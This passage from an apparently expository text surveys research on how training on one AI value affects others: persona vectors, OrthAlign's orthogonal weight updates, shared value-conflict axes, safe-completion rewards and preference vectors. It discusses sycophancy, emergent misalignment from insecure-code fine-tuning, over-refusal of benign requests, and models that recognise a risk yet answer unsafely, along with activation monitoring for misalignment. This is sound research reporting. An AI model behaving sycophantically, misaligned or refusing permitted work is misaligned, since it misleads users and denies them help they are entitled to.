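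If an engineer already knows that two behaviors are coupled, training can suppress the coupling. Hahm and colleagues trained the models to be less likely to show the second behavior, then fine-tuned them on the first. The first behavior appeared in at least 98 per cent of answers and the second in none.

### Predicting what training will change

Directions can still help reveal side effects of fine-tuning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each vector is a difference in means between responses that show the trait and responses that suppress it. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

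To use such a vector p to check a fine-tuned model, a researcher can measure how far training moved the average activation along it:

shift = pᵀ(h̄_after − h̄_before)

A large positive shift suggests that the trait has strengthened. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. The paper also explains why a direction in activation space can be relevant to a change in the weights. Fine-tuning can have the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the residual stream for every prompt. If that vector points along p, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering.

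Persona vectors also seem to be fairly stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in the training of OLMo 3 7B could still steer the finished model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes revealed misalignment before it appeared in the models' answers.

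This is good evidence that geometry can be informative. But the prediction comes from measuring how training changed the activations, while the engineer measured the angle between two vectors before changing anything. After fine-tuning for honesty, the engineer could check whether activations had also moved along the harmlessness direction. A large shift would be a warning, but a shift of zero would not rule out a side effect, because Hahm's corrected vector also had no component along the second behavior's direction where it was added.

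Monitoring a single misalignment direction may not be enough. An earlier study found that models trained on different kinds of bad data had similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) confirmed this for advice and general chat datasets, but found that the directions from these datasets had low and sometimes negative cosines with those from code datasets. Ablating a model's own misalignment direction made it less misaligned, but ablating the direction from a model trained on insecure code made it more misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found nearly orthogonal misalignment directions for different subjects, and concluded that there is no single vector for "evilness".

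The ablation result is stronger evidence than the right angles between directions, which are common by default. It is therefore still uncertain whether misalignment has several independent causes. An engineer who monitors only the direction found by fine-tuning on bad medical advice could miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code.

### Training values in separate parts of the weights

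If training a model on one value can disturb another, a natural remedy is to keep the weight changes for the two values orthogonal. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this. The method trains a model on one value at a time, usually harmlessness first, then helpfulness, then truthfulness.

The method has four steps:

1. Train the model on harmlessness. This changes a weight matrix by ΔW.
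2. Split ΔW into components with a singular value decomposition, ΔW = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are orthogonal output directions, and the singular values in Σ measure how strongly the harmlessness training used each one.
3. Reserve the most strongly used directions for harmlessness and choose how many of the rest to release for the next value. To choose, artificially strengthen some of the little-used directions and measure the effect on the harmlessness data. A search finds the largest number that keeps the loss within a set limit. By default, at least two thirds of the original reward must remain.
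4. Train on helpfulness, but project each gradient onto the released directions. If the columns of Û are those directions, the projection is ÛÛᵀ∇L, where L is the training loss for helpfulness.

Lin and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 and Mistral models. They measured harmlessness by how often a model responded safely to harmful requests, helpfulness by how often a judge preferred its answers, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA. The comparison method trains on the same three values in sequence without the projection. The results below are in per cent, with HelpSteer2 as the source of helpfulness data.

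| Model and training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training on the three values | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3, ordinary training | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3, OrthAlign | 91.3 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| Mistral, before training on the three values | 20.2 | 26.8 | 43.0 |
| Mistral, ordinary training | 39.2 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Mistral, OrthAlign | 88.1 | 67.1 | 65.3 |

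The method prevented most of the loss of harmlessness but lowered helpfulness by 4 to 6 points. This is one of the clearest practical successes for orthogonality, and it shows that restricting where training can change the weights can greatly reduce a side effect.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the results. Let s be a score for harmlessness and Δθ the change that later training makes to the weights. For a small change,

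s(θ + Δθ) − s(θ) ≈ ∇sᵀΔθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

where H contains the second derivatives of the score. If the gradient ∇s lies entirely within the reserved directions and Δθ is orthogonal to them, the first term is zero. Lin and colleagues then prove that the remaining change is at most ½λ‖Δθ‖², where λ is the largest curvature outside the reserved directions.

The proof assumes that the gradient for harmlessness lies within the reserved directions, but whether it does is what an engineer would most need to know. The proof also defines those directions by the curvature H, while the method takes them from the decomposition of ΔW, and it does not show that the two agree. As printed, the bound is also on the wrong side. A higher s means a more harmless model, so an upper limit on the change restricts how much harmlessness can improve, not how much it can fall. Lin and colleagues also assume that the curvature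 is never negative, in which case harmlessness could not fall at all under this approximation.

A second theorem is Pythagoras's theorem applied to weights: if several weight changes are orthogonal, the squared length of their sum equals the sum of their squared lengths. This does not limit what the changes do to behavior. Later layers can combine the outputs of two orthogonal weight changes, just as they can combine two orthogonal steering vectors.

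The experiments also show that some interference remains. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of directions available for helpfulness from 12 to 26, harmlessness fell from 93.8 to 81.3 per cent, even though the method keeps those directions orthogonal to the reserved ones. They explain that a direction that hardly matters after harmlessness training can start to matter once later training strengthens it. The method therefore limits the number of directions as well as keeping them orthogonal.

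The order of training also matters. In a test with two values, a model trained on harmlessness and then helpfulness scored 88.1 per cent on harmlessness and 71.1 on helpfulness. With the order reversed, it scored 92.7 on harmlessness and 61.9 on helpfulness. Lin and colleagues call the method robust to order because the averages are close, at 79.6 and 77.3. But each value scored higher when it was trained last, which suggests that later training still undid part of the earlier training. A model trained only on helpfulness, without the method, scored 77.2, so adding harmlessness afterward may have lowered helpfulness by as much as 15 points.

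Nadaf's experiments suggest that the effect of restricting weight changes depends heavily on which directions are blocked. Projecting the persona subspace out of the activations during training had prevented emergent misalignment. When Nadaf projected the same subspace out of the weight gradients, so that training could not change the weights along it, 26.6 per cent of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent without the projection. The two tests trained different sets of weights, so the comparison is imperfect. Blocking weight directions taken from models that were already misaligned lowered a score for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as blocking random directions, though the statistical evidence was borderline. It also made the model much worse at portraying a bad character on request.

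## Requests that force a choice between values

The compatibility premise requires at least one available response that satisfies both values. If a request has no such response, making a model show more of one value can make it show less of the other, no matter how separately it represents them.

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasp nest without professional help, and the model has three possible answers. Full instructions score 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, general precautions score 0.5 and 0.7, and a refusal that recommends a pest controller scores 0.1 and 0.95. No answer scores highest on both values, and the choice of answer determines both scores.

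Suppose the weights the model gives to helpfulness and harmlessness are orthogonal coordinates, a and b, in its representations. It chooses the answer with the highest total, a × helpfulness + b × harmlessness.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total when a = 1, b = 1 | Total when a = 1.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| General precautions | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
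| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

Raising a from 1 to 1.5 doesn't change b, so the isolation premise holds. But the model switches from precautions to full instructions, and harmlessness falls from 0.7 to 0.2. Raising b from 1 to 2 instead would make the model refuse, and helpfulness would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. A model that represents two values independently still can't act on each one independently when it has to give a single answer. Only the ratio of a to b affects the choice, so the engineer can't use the two controls to set helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

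A weak intervention could miss this. The model keeps giving precautions until a passes 1.25, so raising a to 1.2 would have no side effect at all. (A real model samples its answers, so its average scores would change more gradually.)

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) presents a theory in which geometry determines the trade-off. Assuming linear representations, it defines the alignment tax, or the capability lost to safety, as the squared projection of the safety direction onto the subspace for capabilities. For a direction of length one, this is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the direction and the subspace. An angle of 89 degrees would give a tax of only 0.0003. This theory can describe trade-offs that come from overlapping representations, but the trade-off in the wasp-nest example comes from the list of possible answers and would be the same at any angle.

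### One axis for many conflicts

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, studied how language models respond when values conflict. Their ten values are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, privacy, autonomy, fairness, wellbeing, non-manipulation, transparency, and compliance with an operator's rules. They wrote 379 requests that each put two of these values in conflict, covering 16 pairs. In one request, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest tonight, and in another, a user wants a five-star review of a cafe they have never visited. In most tests, the system prompt also stated which value should take priority.

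Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each of the two values. The difference between the scores is the margin, which is positive if the response favored the first value. Che and Wu predict the margin between values i and j from the model's activation h:

m_ij = (λ_i − λ_j)ᵀAh

The rows of A are a few directions that all the conflicts share, and λ_i is the *loading* of value i on those directions. To find both, Che and Wu first fitted a separate direction for each pair to predict its margin. They then extracted the main directions shared by these fitted directions, and chose the loadings whose differences best reproduced the fitted directions.

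The formula can predict margins for conflicts that were not in the training data. Suppose the values share one direction, with loadings of −0.4 for helpfulness, 0.1 for honesty and 0.3 for privacy. If an activation has a coordinate of 2 along that direction, the margin is 1.0 for honesty over helpfulness and 1.4 for privacy over helpfulness. The predicted margin for privacy over honesty is then 0.4, even if no training example included a conflict between those two values.

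Che and Wu tested this by leaving out one pair at a time in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used one shared direction and the activations from the full response to predict which responses violated the stated priority. The average AUROC for the left-out pairs ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across the models (0.5 is chance). The shared direction captured more than refusal. It beat a refusal direction by 0.07 to 0.15 in three of the four models where Che and Wu could compare them, and in the fourth the difference was unclear.

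The test is good evidence that one axis works for many conflicts and that the loadings usually give the right sign, but it doesn't show that their sizes are accurate. AUROC depends only on how the predictions rank the responses, and with a single shared direction, the difference between two loadings can reverse that ranking but can't otherwise change it.

The outcome is partly predictable before the model writes anything. For three pairs in the Qwen models, Che and Wu predicted violations from the last token of the prompt, using an axis learned from other pairs and some labeled examples of the target pair. Their AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that used only the text.

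### Steering one conflict changes others

The shared axis also affects behavior. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5 7B, Che and Wu set the activation's coordinate along a direction u to a fixed value α at every token:

h′ = h + (α − uᵀh)u

They set α to plus or minus 30 per cent of a typical activation's length and compared the average margins at the two settings. Across eight pairs, directions composed from the other pairs changed the margin by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to each pair's own data and 3.2 for random directions. The composed directions moved the margin the intended way for all eight pairs.

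In another test, the researchers steered the model on each of ten conflicts, using the directions fitted to the other nine one at a time. In 86 per cent of these 90 combinations, the margin moved more than 10 points toward the value that their written policy ranked first. Steering this model to put privacy above autonomy would therefore probably also change how it weighs harmlessness against helpfulness.

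A plausible explanation is that the model has a general tendency either to do what the user asks or to hold back, which helps settle many different conflicts. The model could still represent each value separately and combine them only when selecting a response. Che and Wu's directions represent the outcomes of conflicts rather than individual values, so the directions for honesty and harmlessness could still be orthogonal. The value heads that Ma and colleagues found to be shared between values might contribute to the axis, but Che and Wu did not examine individual heads.

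The choice of conflicts may exaggerate how general the axis is. Nine of the 13 value pairs used to learn the axis for predicting unseen conflicts involved helpfulness or autonomy, so the axis may largely contrast these two values with the rest. The directions for conflicts involving either value had projections of 0.33 to 0.65 on the axis. For conflicts between protective values, such as fairness and privacy, the projections were only 0.00 to 0.32 in magnitude, and predictions were weaker.

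The loadings could also be wrong when a value appeared in few conflicts. Privacy appeared in only one of the ten pairs the method learned from, and the method predicted the wrong sign for honesty against privacy in 88 per cent of resampled datasets for Qwen2.5 14B and 85 per cent for Mistral 7B. Adding pairs improved the result.

The engineer's pair, honesty and harmlessness, was not among the eight conflicts in the main steering test. Seven of the eight involved helpfulness or autonomy, and the effect was small for the eighth, honesty against wellbeing. A change in the margin could come from a rise in one value, a fall in the other, or both. The steering results come from one layer of one model, with a single language model as the judge.

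### Weighing truth against kindness

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used only language models' choices, not their activations, to infer how the models weigh values. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The researchers tell the model the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and ask it to choose what the expert would say from four descriptions and their negations.

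To interpret the choices, the researchers used a model that psychologists had developed for polite speech in humans. It gives each phrase u a utility

U(u) = ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)

and assumes that the speaker chooses phrases with a higher U more often. The informational part, U_inf, measures how well a listener could work out the true rating. The social part, U_soc, is higher when the phrase suggests a better rating. The presentational part, U_pre, measures how well the phrase conveys the balance between truth and kindness that the speaker wants to *appear* to have. That balance is φ, which runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information).

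Murthy and colleagues fitted these weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Models that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than models that didn't, which means they presented themselves as more informative. Telling a model to be informative or to make the listener feel good shifted its weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same goals shift people's weights. When told to make the listener feel good, the models put a lot of weight on appearing kind and little on information or the listener's feelings, which the researchers interpret as a sign of sycophancy.

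They also followed two open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through eight combinations of model, feedback data and training method. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the method, so a model's balance between truth and kindness may depend heavily on its earlier training.

These weights describe how a model decides, but much of the trade-off comes from the experiment's design. The three weights are shares of a mixture, so raising one lowers at least one of the others. The model also has to choose one of eight short phrases. In an ordinary conversation, it could say that the cake was dry, praise the flavor and suggest a shorter baking time, which would be both honest and kind.

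### When a better answer exists

The wasp-nest trade-off may also be partly avoidable. A fourth answer could explain how to treat the nest from a safe distance, what to wear, and when to stop and call a professional. If it scored 0.85 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, the model would choose it at both weightings in the table, so raising a from 1 to 1.5 would leave harmlessness unchanged.

OpenAI has tried to train models to find such answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

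The newer method rewards the safety of the answer itself. If h is its helpfulness and s its safety, each from 0 to 1, the reward is

r = h × s

In the wasp-nest example, using the harmlessness scores for s, full instructions would get 0.18, precautions 0.35, the refusal 0.095 and the fourth answer 0.765. Multiplying the scores penalizes answers that do badly on either, so training favors answers that do reasonably well on both. Helpfulness also includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative.

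Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which used the new method. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behavior.

| Comparison | Safe answers: refusal training | Safe answers: new method | More helpful answer: refusal training | More helpful answer: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
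| Controlled experiment | 87 | 90 | 30 | 53 |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85 | 90 | 32 | 56 |

The controlled experiment is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, since those models differ in many other ways. In the experiment, helpfulness rose substantially with no loss of safety, so much of the earlier trade-off came from the training method rather than the requests. The remaining mistakes also tended to be less severe. Of the unsafe answers that the two production models gave to questions about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

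A later benchmark also suggests that caution need not make answers much less helpful. For *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to generate sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. They kept 115 sets after checks by a second language model and by people, and tested 20 models on them. Unsafe answers scored 0, and safe ones scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. When a model's answers to the benign and ambiguous versions were both safe, the ambiguous one scored only 0.04 lower on average. Most of the points lost on ambiguous requests were due to unsafe answers rather than less helpful safe ones.

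But vague answers were an unreliable compromise. When models responded to ambiguous requests with general answers on the original topic, 58 per cent of the answers were unsafe, compared with 52 per cent of direct answers. When they turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, only 19 per cent were unsafe. Models may have given different kinds of answers to different requests, so the comparison doesn't prove that reframing made the answers safer, but it does suggest that the fourth wasp-nest answer is a better target than general precautions.

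Uppaal and colleagues also found that a model can identify a risk and still answer unsafely. They took ambiguous requests that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what kind of answer would be appropriate. Some models, notably GPT-5.4, often replied that they should limit their help or refuse. Answers also varied with wording, and in 25 per cent of cases paraphrases of the same ambiguous request produced both safe and unsafe answers.

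### Trade-offs that training doesn't remove

Training may not lead a model to a good answer even when one exists. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models on simulated tool-use tasks. In one task, a user asks the model to increase a patient's medication without giving the new dose. An agent that guesses the dose scores 1 out of 3 on safety and 3 on helpfulness, while one that asks for the dose scores 3 on safety and 2 on helpfulness. Across the tasks, agents that gather information to find a safe approach and then act typically score 3 on both.

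Plaut trained the models on safety, on helpfulness, on one after the other, and on both at once. In every case, gains on one score tended to come with losses on the other, and a single downward-sloping line explained 77 per cent of the variation. The result of training on both at once fell on the same line, even though the training data included responses from models that did well on both.

The tasks alone therefore did not cause the trade-off, and when a task has an answer that is both safe and helpful, the loss is spillover. The cause could be the training method, too little data for the combined goal or something about how the models represent the two values, but Plaut did not test these explanations. Other models do better. One evaluator scored GPT-5 at 2.62 for safety and 2.49 for helpfulness, and GPT-4.1 at 1.77 and 2.60, so GPT-5 was much safer and only slightly less helpful.

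### Choosing a balance after training

Where a trade-off remains, separate representations can help a developer choose a balance. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained one copy of a model to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's. The result is a vector φ_help in the space of weights. They made φ_harmless in the same way and added both to the original weights θ:

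θ′ = θ + η_help φ_help + η_harmless φ_harmless

A developer can change the two coefficients, η_help and η_harmless, without retraining the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing them moved helpfulness and harmlessness smoothly in the intended directions, with only mild trade-offs.

This control worked even though the two vectors were not orthogonal. Their cosines were 0.34 to 0.40 in the three models tested, which correspond to angles of about 66 to 70 degrees. Liang and colleagues think the overlap may explain why the trade-off was mild, because changes that serve partly compatible goals are less likely to work against each other.

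They also added a vector for honesty to Llama 3.2 3B, which already had the other two. Its honesty score rose from −1.17 to 0.35, while harmlessness fell only from 3.59 to 3.37 and helpfulness rose from 1.39 to 2.27. (The scores come from separate reward models, so their scales are not comparable.) The engineer would welcome this result, but adding a fourth vector, for emotionally supportive counseling, lowered honesty to −0.07, harmlessness to 2.67 and helpfulness to 1.01. Every score was still higher than in the original model.
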